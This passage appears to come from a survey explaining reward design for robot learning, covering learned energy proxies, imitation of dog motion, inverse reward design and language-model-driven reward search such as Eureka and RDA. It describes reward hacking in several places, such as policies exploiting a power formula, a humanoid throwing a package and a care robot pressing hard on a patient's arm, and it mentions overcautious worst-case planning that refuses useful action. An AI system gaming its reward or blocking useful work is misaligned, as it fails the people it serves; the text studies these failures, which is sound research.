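An energy formula can discourage vibration but still estimate battery use poorly. A motor that holds up a leg without moving does no mechanical work, so the power term used by Fu and colleagues is zero, even though the motor draws current and heats up. Bjelonic and colleagues add a term for this heat, but a formula still leaves out much of what happens between the battery and the joints.

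Nai, You and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, replaced the formula with a model trained on measurements. They ran a trained policy on a real Unitree Go1 and recorded the current from its battery. They then trained a neural network to predict this current from the motors' torques and speeds, which the simulator can supply. Next, they continued policy training in simulation with the predicted current as a penalty, and tested the best six policies on the robot to collect new data. They went through this cycle four times.

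For comparison, they trained the same starting policy with a standard formula for mechanical power and motor heat. For each method, they tested 24 policies on the robot and report the best. The table gives the reduction in power relative to the starting policy, after subtracting the power the robot uses when its motors are idle.

| Speed (metres per second) | Formula | Learned from battery current |
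|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 28.4% |
| 0.8 | 6.2% | 27.0% |
| 1.1 | 5.0% | 24.2% |

The formula's predictions were worse than these numbers suggest. Among the policies tested on the robot, those with larger predicted savings tended to save less, and many used more power than before, even though they improved the score in simulation. Battery use was the actual task metric, so this is reward hacking, even though an engineer would consider the formula reasonable.

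A learned measurement is also a proxy, so a policy can exploit its errors. The network is accurate only for movements like those in its training data, so Nai and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep each new policy close to an earlier one. They also kept testing on the robot because the network's predictions were still inaccurate for some policies. The method removes one source of error but still needs tuning. In each cycle, they tried several reward weights and KL limits because the best settings changed as the network did. The method also needed 384,000 samples from the real robot, and the team tested it on one robot on flat ground.

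### Learning a style from a dog

Escontrela and colleagues wanted to do without the 13 hand-written terms altogether. They took 4.5 seconds of motion-capture recordings of a German Shepherd and adapted the movements to the A1's body. A classifier then learned to tell the dog's movements from the simulated robot's, with a target score D of 1 for the dog and −1 for the robot. The robot receives a style reward of

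$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big\{0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big\}$$

The style reward is 1 when the classifier labels the robot's motion as the dog's and 0 when it distinguishes the two with high confidence. The full reward weights style at 0.65 and following speed commands at 0.35. Dogs don't move by vibrating their feet, so vibrating earns little style reward and needs no hand-written penalty.

They compared the rewards in simulation. Cost of transport is energy use divided by weight and distance.

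| Reward | Speed when told 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport | Speed when told 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed commands only | 0.42 | 14.03 | 1.61 | 5.18 |
| With 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| With the learned style | 0.36 | 1.07 | 1.52 | 1.12 |

The learned style gave the most energy-efficient gait, though the robot was somewhat slower than commanded. The real A1 also switched by itself from pacing to a canter, in which all its feet briefly left the ground, when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. The paper's other hardware results are also mostly descriptions, with no measured comparison of energy use.

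With this method, the designer chooses recordings instead of penalties. The method needs an animal with a body similar enough to the robot's, and someone has to adapt the animal's movements. Fu and colleagues object that a gait copied from a reference may look realistic without being efficient for the robot. The A1 results only partly address this objection, because they compare the method with hand-written penalties and not with a reward for saving energy. The policy can depart somewhat from the recordings, since it tracked speeds that the dog never ran at. But if a task required movements no dog makes, the two parts of the reward would conflict. Escontrela and colleagues still randomized friction, mass and motor strength.

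### Learning in one simulator, checking in another

The remedies for bad physics are based on the assumption that policies learn better in a more accurate simulator. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) dispute this for two reasons in *Too Much of a Good Thing*. Most of them work at Apptronik, which makes the humanoid robot Apollo.

One practical problem is simulator lock-in. Simulators compute physics in different ways, so values fitted in one may be wrong in another. Once a team has spent months matching one simulator to its robot, switching takes too much work, even if another simulator has better tools for learning.

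The other concerns how large robots explore. Early in training, the policy sends random target angles to the joints. These make a light robot stutter, and the stutter soon turns into quick little steps. A heavy robot needs much stiffer joint control to hold itself up against gravity. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass increases eightfold. The team estimates that the stiffness it needs increases 16-fold, but the available torque only eightfold. A random error in the target angle that used 40% of the small robot's torque therefore uses 80% of the large robot's. The large robot's motors keep hitting their limits, so it learns little from its random movements. Softer control would help it learn, but the resulting policy would transfer badly.

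They solve this with two simulators. The first, IsaacLab, has an idealised Apollo with soft joint control and no joint friction, delays or torque limits. While a policy learns to walk there, a second network learns to predict the robot's next joint positions, body pose and foot contacts. The team then trains a new policy in MuJoCo, on a model carefully matched to the real robot, and rewards it for following those predictions. The new policy can use quite different motor commands from the old one as long as the robot makes the same movements.

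Exploits should be easy to find in the first simulator, since it places no limit on torque. The second stage should filter out many of them, because a movement that needs impossible torque can't be reproduced there. An ugly but feasible gait, such as dragging one foot, could pass through both stages. The designer still has to write a reward for the first simulator and an imitation reward for the second, and still needs a MuJoCo model that matches the robot. The procedure mainly saves the work of matching every new simulator to the hardware.

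The evidence is a single case study. The final policy ran on the real Apollo without further training, but the paper gives no speeds, fall rates or number of trials. It also doesn't compare the result with a policy trained directly in MuJoCo, so it can't show that training in the more accurate simulator would have produced a worse policy. In two of the cases above, greater accuracy helped. Minitaur learned only a slow walk in its original simulator but learned to gallop after Tan and colleagues improved the model of its motors, and Spot became faster after its simulator was fitted to real data. But both robots have four legs, and the argument about exploration applies mainly to large, heavy humanoids.

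## Can an imperfect reward be checked, or read as evidence of intent?

A designer can find some faults in a reward function before training by calculating the returns of a few behaviours whose ranking is obvious and checking whether the returns give the same ranking. This takes minutes of arithmetic, while most of the remedies in the previous section take training runs or time on a robot. But a check finds only the faults that someone thinks to look for. Inverse reward design is an attempt to handle the others by having the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and stay uncertain about anything the designer never tested.

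### Eight checks on driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. They studied ten of the reward functions in detail and had to write to the papers' authors, because only one of the ten papers described its task completely. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the top four in the paper's table shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

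| What to look for | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Shaping that could change the best policy | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 studied in detail separated it from the true reward |
| A higher return for a clearly worse drive | 7 of 9 |
| Too much tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 |
| A reward for bad behaviour seen in trained policies | One mild case, a racing car that kept to the centre of the track |
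| A missing outcome | Not counted |
| The same outcome counted twice | Not counted |
| Tuning by trial and error | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues suspect they found no dramatic exploits like the circling boat because designers refine their rewards by trial and error. A designer who sees the car driving in circles will patch the reward before publishing it, so the faults that remain are ones that don't show up in the training videos.

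### Working out the crash risk

To test for the more serious faults, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that crashes halfway, one that arrives safely, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They estimated each drive's undiscounted return. These are their results for three of the published rewards.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
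| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The town and roundabout rewards give a much higher return for driving to a certain crash than for leaving the car parked, though almost anyone would prefer to leave it parked. The town reward gives 1 for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress offsets wrecking the car. The roundabout reward deducts 10 for a collision, which the car makes up in about a fifth of a second of driving. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison had the same fault, although one of the seven was for a racing video game.

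The intersection reward from Isele and colleagues (2018) ranks the three drives correctly. The car loses 0.01 on every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes 4 seconds and that a parked car stays put until the 20-second time limit. The return is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for arriving, −1 for staying parked and −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 for crashing halfway.

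In practice a car that sets off might arrive or might crash. If it arrives with probability p, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

So under this reward, a car that crashes on one trip in six scores no worse than a parked one. That car drives about five complete turns of 20 metres and half of a failed one per collision, or 0.11 kilometres. The assumptions make little difference. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Isele and colleagues used in training, the distance is still about 0.14 kilometres.

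The strictest of the nine rewards set a standard of about 1 kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 drives 2,000 times as far per collision. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to hold a car to even that driver's standard.

Knox and colleagues accept the objection that a car facing such a penalty would learn never to move, because it crashes all the time early in training. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, much as Aractingi and colleagues did with their walking penalties. They didn't test either idea on a car. A lenient penalty may therefore be a reasonable training aid, but the designer still has to write down the true reward, which the papers that used shaping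 hadn't done.

They also suggest pricing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. But the designer still has to decide what to price. Suppose one car always stops halfway to the destination, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Paying for average progress would give both cars the same reward, though most passengers would much rather have a trip cancelled than be left halfway.

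### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this kind of comparison into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. A person looks at pairs of trajectories and picks the better one in each, and the designer calculates which has the higher return. The coefficient is

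$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that only the person calls a tie. It is a version of Kendall's rank correlation, which Booth and colleagues used to compare learning contexts, so a score of 1 again means complete agreement.

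In their example, which also uses a car, arriving returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and crashing returns −50. A car that arrives 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above the parked car, though a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, which is a weakness. The one disagreement here is about whether a 10% chance of crashing is acceptable. Ranking 12 items involves 66 pairs, so one disagreement like it would still leave a score of 0.97. A designer needs to see which pairs disagree as well as the score.

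Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score, provided that the compared trajectories start from the same distribution of states and never end. The score can also be computed without a trained policy or a "correct" reward, whereas distances between reward functions, such as EPIC (Gleave and colleagues, 2021), need a correct reward for comparison. EPIC removes differences due to shaping and scale from two rewards, then measures how well the results correlate. This could help someone check that a rewritten reward still matches an accepted one, but not someone writing the first version.

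Two small user studies tested whether the coefficient helps. The second is in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026).

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty | Tune eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft |
| Participants | 11, each with and without the score | 6 with the score, 5 without |
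| Measure | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Trained agents landed on the pad |
| Without the score | 65% | 20% |
| With the score | 93% | 63% |

In the 2025 study, 55% of participants did no better than guessing, which would have been right half the time, when they could see only the reward functions. However, Muslimani and colleagues ranked the trajectories using the task metric instead of a human expert. The score therefore summarised agreement with the same metric that determined the right answers, and nobody had to spend time producing the ranking.

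The Lunar Lander study was more realistic, since one of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing in each. Both groups could see the returns of the paired trajectories, so the score added only a running total. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it comes from very few people. The control group's mean of 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, those figures imply that one person's reward nearly always worked and the other four nearly always failed. Tuning was also still slow, as participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

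Muslimani and colleagues then used a smooth version of the coefficient to learn the weights automatically from the same 148 choices. Agents trained on the learned rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard method of learning from preferences, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents trained on the hand-designed reward that comes with Lunar Lander landed on the pad 100% of the time. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, however, the learned reward led to faster laps than the default one, averaging 271 seconds instead of 276. The method set only one weight in that game, the one on progress along the track, and raised it from 1 to 7.

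Even a perfect coefficient doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can learn from the reward. Booth and colleagues tested a rescaled task metric in Hungry Thirsty. Ignoring discounting, it ranks every episode correctly, but agents learned poorly from it at the higher learning rate.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers test a reward in particular environments and stop adjusting it once it produces good behaviour there. The finished reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those environments and poor evidence of what they want anywhere else. If they never thought of lava, for example, they can't have ranked driving through it against other outcomes.

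They assume that the reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(ξ), where the features might count the cells of grass and dirt that a robot crosses. The designer has true weights w* in mind but writes down weights w̃ after testing them in a training environment M̃. The better the resulting behaviour is by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write those weights:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*}\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

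Here φ̃ is the average feature count when the robot follows w̃ in the training environment. The number β describes how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the designer writes rewards at random, and at a very large β the designer almost always finds the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular weights w are the true ones:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi')\, d\tilde w'$$

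P(w) is the prior, the probability of the weights w before seeing the written reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, where φ̃′ stands for the behaviour each would have produced. Without Z(w), the calculation would favour weights that give every behaviour a high reward, which is no evidence that the designer wanted this particular behaviour.

### Lava, worked through

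In the paper's main example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. The numbers here are made up to keep the arithmetic short. Crossing each cell of dirt gives a reward of -1. The training map has a route over five cells of dirt and a shorter one over three cells of grass, and the reward Alice writes makes the robot take the dirt route.

Suppose the true penalty for grass is either 1 or 3 per cell, with equal prior probability. Suppose also that half the rewards Alice could have written lead to each route, and that β = 1.

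| True cost of grass | Return on dirt route | Return on grass route | Probability that Alice's reward picks dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −5 | −9 | 0.98 |

The probability that grass costs 3 is therefore 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%. Alice's choice told the robot a good deal about grass.

Alice's reward gives the robot no information about lava. The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero for every reward she might have written. Whatever the true weight on lava is, the formula multiplies it by zero, so the robot's belief about lava stays the same as its prior. This is true even though Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0, which, read literally, would mean that lava is harmless.

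The robot now works on a new map, where reaching the target is worth 10. A short route crosses two cells of dirt and two of unfamiliar terrain, and a detour crosses six cells of dirt. Under the prior, the unfamiliar terrain is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 per cell.

| Weight on unfamiliar terrain | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (lava) | −12 | 4 |
| 0 (as written) | 8 | 4 |
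| 10 (gold) | 28 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 4 |
| Worst case | −12 | 4 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally chooses the short route and drives into the lava. So does a robot that maximises the average over its beliefs, because averaging discards the uncertainty that the inference worked out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. They sample several sets of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory that does best under the least favourable set:

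$$\xi^{\text{safe}} = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{i}\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

With this rule, the robot takes the detour.

The worst case depends on what counts as zero. Adding a constant to a feature doesn't affect a planner that maximises the average, but it can change what a worst-case planner chooses. If the starting position counts as zero, an unsure robot tends to stay put. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results in their tests when they set zero to the average feature counts from training, so that an unsure robot tries to do roughly what it did in training. They expect the right zero point to vary by situation.

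"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot could detect lava, or had two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava, one reading it as grass and the other as the target. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers per cell. In both, it entered lava less often with inverse reward design than when it took the reward literally.

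Results were worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labeled a lava cell as the target. In all of these tests, the researchers drew the rewards at random or fixed them in advance instead of having people write them. The experiments therefore show that the inference can work when its assumptions roughly hold, but they don't test whether those assumptions describe real designers.

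### Getting more evidence from the designer

A reward that works in training shows which behaviour the designer likes best there, but not how they would rank the others. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Active Inverse Reward Design* with a program that buys flights. Alice adjusts its reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight over a $6 flight with a layover. The program never picks an overnight flight during testing, so she forgets to penalise them, and it later buys one. Their method asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One leads the program to pick a cheap overnight flight, and the other a more expensive daytime flight. Her choice shows that she dislikes flying overnight, even though neither flight is her favourite.

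In simulation, as few as five small questions like this led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. This approach also needed much less computation, since Z only has to cover the handful of rewards in the question. But the simulated designers answered according to the same probability formula that the method assumes, and real people may not.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. This avoids the frustrating cycle in which fixing the behaviour in one room breaks it in another. The inference multiplies the likelihoods together, so the true weights have to explain all the rewards at once:

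$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

They tested this with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. Across both studies, participants spent 51% less time on average when they wrote a separate reward for each environment than when they wrote one reward for all of them. The shortfall from the best possible return in new environments was also 70% smaller. The separate rewards still did better when the team applied the same kind of inference to the single reward, so the inference alone doesn't explain the gain.

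Participants recruited online moved sliders until the robot copied a path shown on the screen. A real designer also has to decide what the path should be, which may be harder. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types, and it largely disappeared with two or all five. Participants saved time with five environments, but the difference was not significant with three, seven or nine. Because the robot planned with the average of its reward estimates, this version does not protect against lava.

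The designer also has to think of suitable environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automate that part by searching for the environment in which the designer's next reward would reduce uncertainty the most. For a candidate environment M, the score is

$$f(M) = H(w \mid \text{rewards so far}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{rewards so far and a reward for } M)\big]$$

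where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An environment scores well if the rewards that are still plausible lead to different behaviour in it, which is also where the current reward is likely to fail.

A test of this method used a reward with six features for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. With simulated designers, the method led to good rewards faster than picking environments at random or picking the most crowded roads. One revealing case was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

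Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then used the method for four rounds each. The rewards they designed with it led to fewer violations of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, than rewards designed with the other two ways of choosing environments. In some of the most useful scenes, the car broke none of the rules. In several of these, it narrowly missed another vehicle, which an automatic test for collisions would not have flagged.

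### Where the assumptions fail

#### Missing features

The robot can be uncertain only about the weights of features it has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if a robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would match the true reward. Similarly, if a walking robot's reward has no feature that responds to vibrating feet, inference about the weights on speed and body height will not make the robot wary of vibrating. In He and Dragan's method, the designer can add a feature later, but the method then has to reconsider all the earlier rewards.

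#### Designers who are wrong in training

The formula assumes that the written reward works well in training. Experts whose rewards were valid only on easy layouts fit that assumption if those were the layouts they had tested. An expert whose reward makes drinking forever the best policy does not fit it. If Alice has nothing against grass and steered the robot round it by mistake, the robot in the worked example assigns 89% probability to a false conclusion. With β = 2, which treats her as more reliable, that probability rises to 98%.

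A subtler error in inferring intent arises when designers tune a reward to suit a learning algorithm. Seo and colleagues strengthened the penalties on their humanoid because FastTD3 needed stronger ones than PPO did. A method that infers intent by assuming the agent is a near-perfect planner would mistake the stronger penalties for a change in what the designers wanted. Modelling the actual algorithm would avoid this mistake, but would require training a policy for every candidate reward.

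Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object that a single true reward may not exist if the designer misunderstands the robot's world. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the designer mixes up the switches. A reward that looks right to the designer sends the robot to the unsafe state, and one that sends it to the safe state looks wrong. They argue that this rules out inverse reward design. They propose that the robot infer which states the designer expects it to reach or avoid, then look for a policy that meets those expectations in the real environment.

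Their example works only if the reward is given for pressing a switch. If the reward can depend on the state the robot reaches, a reward of 1 for the safe state is correct however the switches are arranged. Similarly, in the earlier example from Fu and colleagues, shaping based on the room actually reached still worked after the doors were swapped. Inverse reward design faces a harder case when a designer leaves something out because they believe it can't happen. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention a robot whose owner wrongly assumes it can't jump onto the table.

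#### Too much computation

To calculate Z exactly, the robot would have to work out the best behaviour for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling a limited number of rewards, or by treating the behaviour from training as if it were β expert demonstrations and applying inverse reinforcement learning.

Searching for environments adds computation, because He and Dragan's method has to solve a planning problem for each sampled reward in each candidate environment. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, that is 100,000 problems per round. Their simplified car has known dynamics, so a computer can solve many of these problems at once. If each problem instead needed a 20-minute training run, the time Rudin and colleagues needed to train walking on rough terrain, a single round would take nearly four years on one machine. He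 and Dragan call naive use of reinforcement learning inside the inference intractable and leave open how to combine the two more efficiently.

#### Caution that blocks useful action

In the table of routes, the worst-case planner takes the detour even when the unfamiliar terrain is gold, earning a return of 4 instead of 28. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that robots will need to ask the designer questions when they are unsure. One question about the terrain would be enough here, but a robot that meets something unfamiliar every few seconds can't keep stopping to ask. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) continues work that combines questions with caution. It describes a cautious policy as one that prefers actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. Such a policy would also steer a robot away from gold.

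Two papers from 2026 also treat a written reward as uncertain but use that idea differently. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models the proxy as a random quantity that depends on the true reward. It assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment the agent faces. This assumption suits a general theory, but it leaves out the designer's testing environment, which allowed Alice's robot to trust her about grass but not about lava.

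*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the reward gap as the proxy reward minus the true reward for each state and action, and aims to weaken learning updates wherever that gap is likely to be large. Nobody can observe the true reward, so the method has to estimate where the proxy is unreliable. If it estimates low uncertainty for a state where the proxy is badly wrong, the agent will learn from the error at nearly full strength.

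## Does automating reward design solve the problem?

Inverse reward design still needs a person to write the first reward. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to automate that step too, along with most of the training, checking and revising that follows. On many simulated tasks, the models have written better rewards than experts did. But an automated search has to score the trained policies, and if that score is wrong, the search will favour rewards that produce policies exploiting the mistake.

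### How the loop works

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for later systems. It tackles the reward design problem directly, and one search goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes. It doesn't see any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, each made up of named terms.
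3. PPO trains a policy on each reward function that runs without errors.
4. A fitness function scores each policy. For a humanoid told to run as fast as possible, the score is simply how far it gets.
5. The program keeps the best reward and lists how each of its terms, and the fitness, changed during training.
6. GPT-4 reads the list and writes 16 revised rewards. Its instructions include rules of thumb, such as rescaling or dropping a term whose value hardly changes.

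Steps 3 to 6 repeat until GPT-4 has written five batches. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so each final reward was the best of up to 400 candidates. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores instead of the list in step 5, average performance fell by 28.6%.

### What Eureka achieved

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards did at least as well as the experts' rewards on 24 of them. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0% is the result of training on the fitness function and 100% is the result with the expert's reward. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Eureka, because the PPO settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards.

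Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. Eureka also helped a simulated five-fingered hand learn to spin a pen, which no earlier method had done. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then to follow a spinning sequence.

On every task where the team started Eureka from an expert's reward, the result beat both that reward and the one Eureka had written from scratch. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. That fits Booth and colleagues' study, in which most of the experts ranked the four states sensibly but didn't mention that rewards accumulate.

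A single draft from a language model is much less reliable than a search. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write shaping rewards for small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One draft gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so it walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent rode in circles for much the same reason in 1998.

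Their system then ran a short training session, checked for warning signs such as a high return with a low success rate, and asked the model to revise its code. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

| Puzzle | No shaping | One draft | After revision | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Corridor with a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
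| Gap in a field of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Revision may have helped less than the table suggests, because the prompt for revisions also listed common mistakes in reward design. When Wang and colleagues put the same advice in the prompt for the first draft, none of six comparisons showed a reliable benefit from revising. The check for reward hacking also raised false alarms. In a separate test with only three runs per version, removing the check increased success in the corridor from 71% to 100%.

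### Choosing rewards by watching the robot

A fitness score may not distinguish between good and bad ways of finishing a task. In one task from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, the robot has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package there.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fitness score with a vision-language model, which processes text and images. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and write a reward with a term for each. After training, GPT-5 uses videos of each policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains each score. The reward with the highest average score advances to the next round, and GPT-5 revises the subtasks and the code.

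On the package task, an early policy pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 detected that the hands had little contact with the box and multiplied the reward for moving it by the weaker of the two hands' contact signals, so pushing with the torso alone earned none of that reward. The robot reached full success within two rounds, but its alignment score, a measure of how closely it followed the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the whole search.

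| Reward | Alignment, tabletop tasks | Success, tabletop tasks | Alignment, humanoid tasks | Success, humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The difference between Eureka and RDA is small on the 12 tabletop tasks and large on the four humanoid ones. But GPT-4.1, another vision-language model, gave the alignment scores. If it misses some of the same errors as GPT-5, RDA could improve its score without following the instructions any better. Throwing a package is easy to see on video, so the improvement on that task is probably real. A second model's score is much weaker evidence for something like contact force, which is hard to see on video.

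### Comparing the methods on equal terms

By 2026 there were many such systems, but their papers had tested them with different models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a benchmark called BIRD to compare them fairly. The paper tested six published methods, including Eureka and RDA, on 21 tasks from four suites. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method trained 40 policies per search except CARD, which trained four.

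REvolve, which keeps separate populations of rewards and combines good rewards from them, did best on three suites and came second to RDA on HumanoidBench. Most differences between the other methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD where it applied. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end
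- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- scoring rewards by task success
- keeping the last four exchanges in the prompt

With 30 tests, chance alone could easily produce one apparent benefit, so even this short list may include a choice that doesn't help. The choices that didn't clearly help included environment source code in the prompt, tips on reward design and more elaborate kinds of search.

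The researchers then tried 24 configurations based on RDA on four robot-arm tasks. The final version, ERA-U, added five simple choices to RDA, such as having the model describe its design before coding it and keeping the previous best reward until a new one beats it. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own reward function or, on the robot-arm tasks, by the benchmark's success signal. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and the order stayed the same when the tasks used in development were excluded.

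### What people saw in the videos

Two of the BIRD researchers then rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally.

Of the 67 HumanoidBench policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward (the reward supplied with the benchmark) for walking or crawling. The raters judged all nine unnatural. The fault is in the reference reward rather than the learning algorithm, because the scripted policies that hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much. The reward fails to distinguish these movements from walking.

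Another policy, meant to scratch a patient's itch, did well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate reward in the benchmark meant to represent patients' preferences, including comfort, but the search did not use that reward.

The table compares the raters' completion scores with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

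| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (mostly simple locomotion) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, people gave higher scores than the benchmark did. The arm often appeared to be in the right place, and the camera was too far away to show whether the tool touched the patient. The benchmark is probably closer to the truth in this case. On HumanoidBench, people gave lower scores because the robots stayed upright and moved forward in ways the raters would not call walking. Adding human raters would help with the second problem but not the first.

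Both raters co-wrote the paper, and they rated few of the same clips. On those clips, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. The correlation for Assistax is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76. These limitations matter more for the table than for the nine strange gaits, because few people would rate frantic flailing as natural walking.

### When a visual judge supplies the reward

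RDA and ERA-U use a vision-language model to choose among a few dozen trained policies. BIRD used Claude Opus 5 for this. When policies performed badly, the model's completion scores were about as close to the benchmark's as people's scores were. On high-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42, while people's stayed near 0.23. A model used this way becomes less useful for choosing between policies as they improve.

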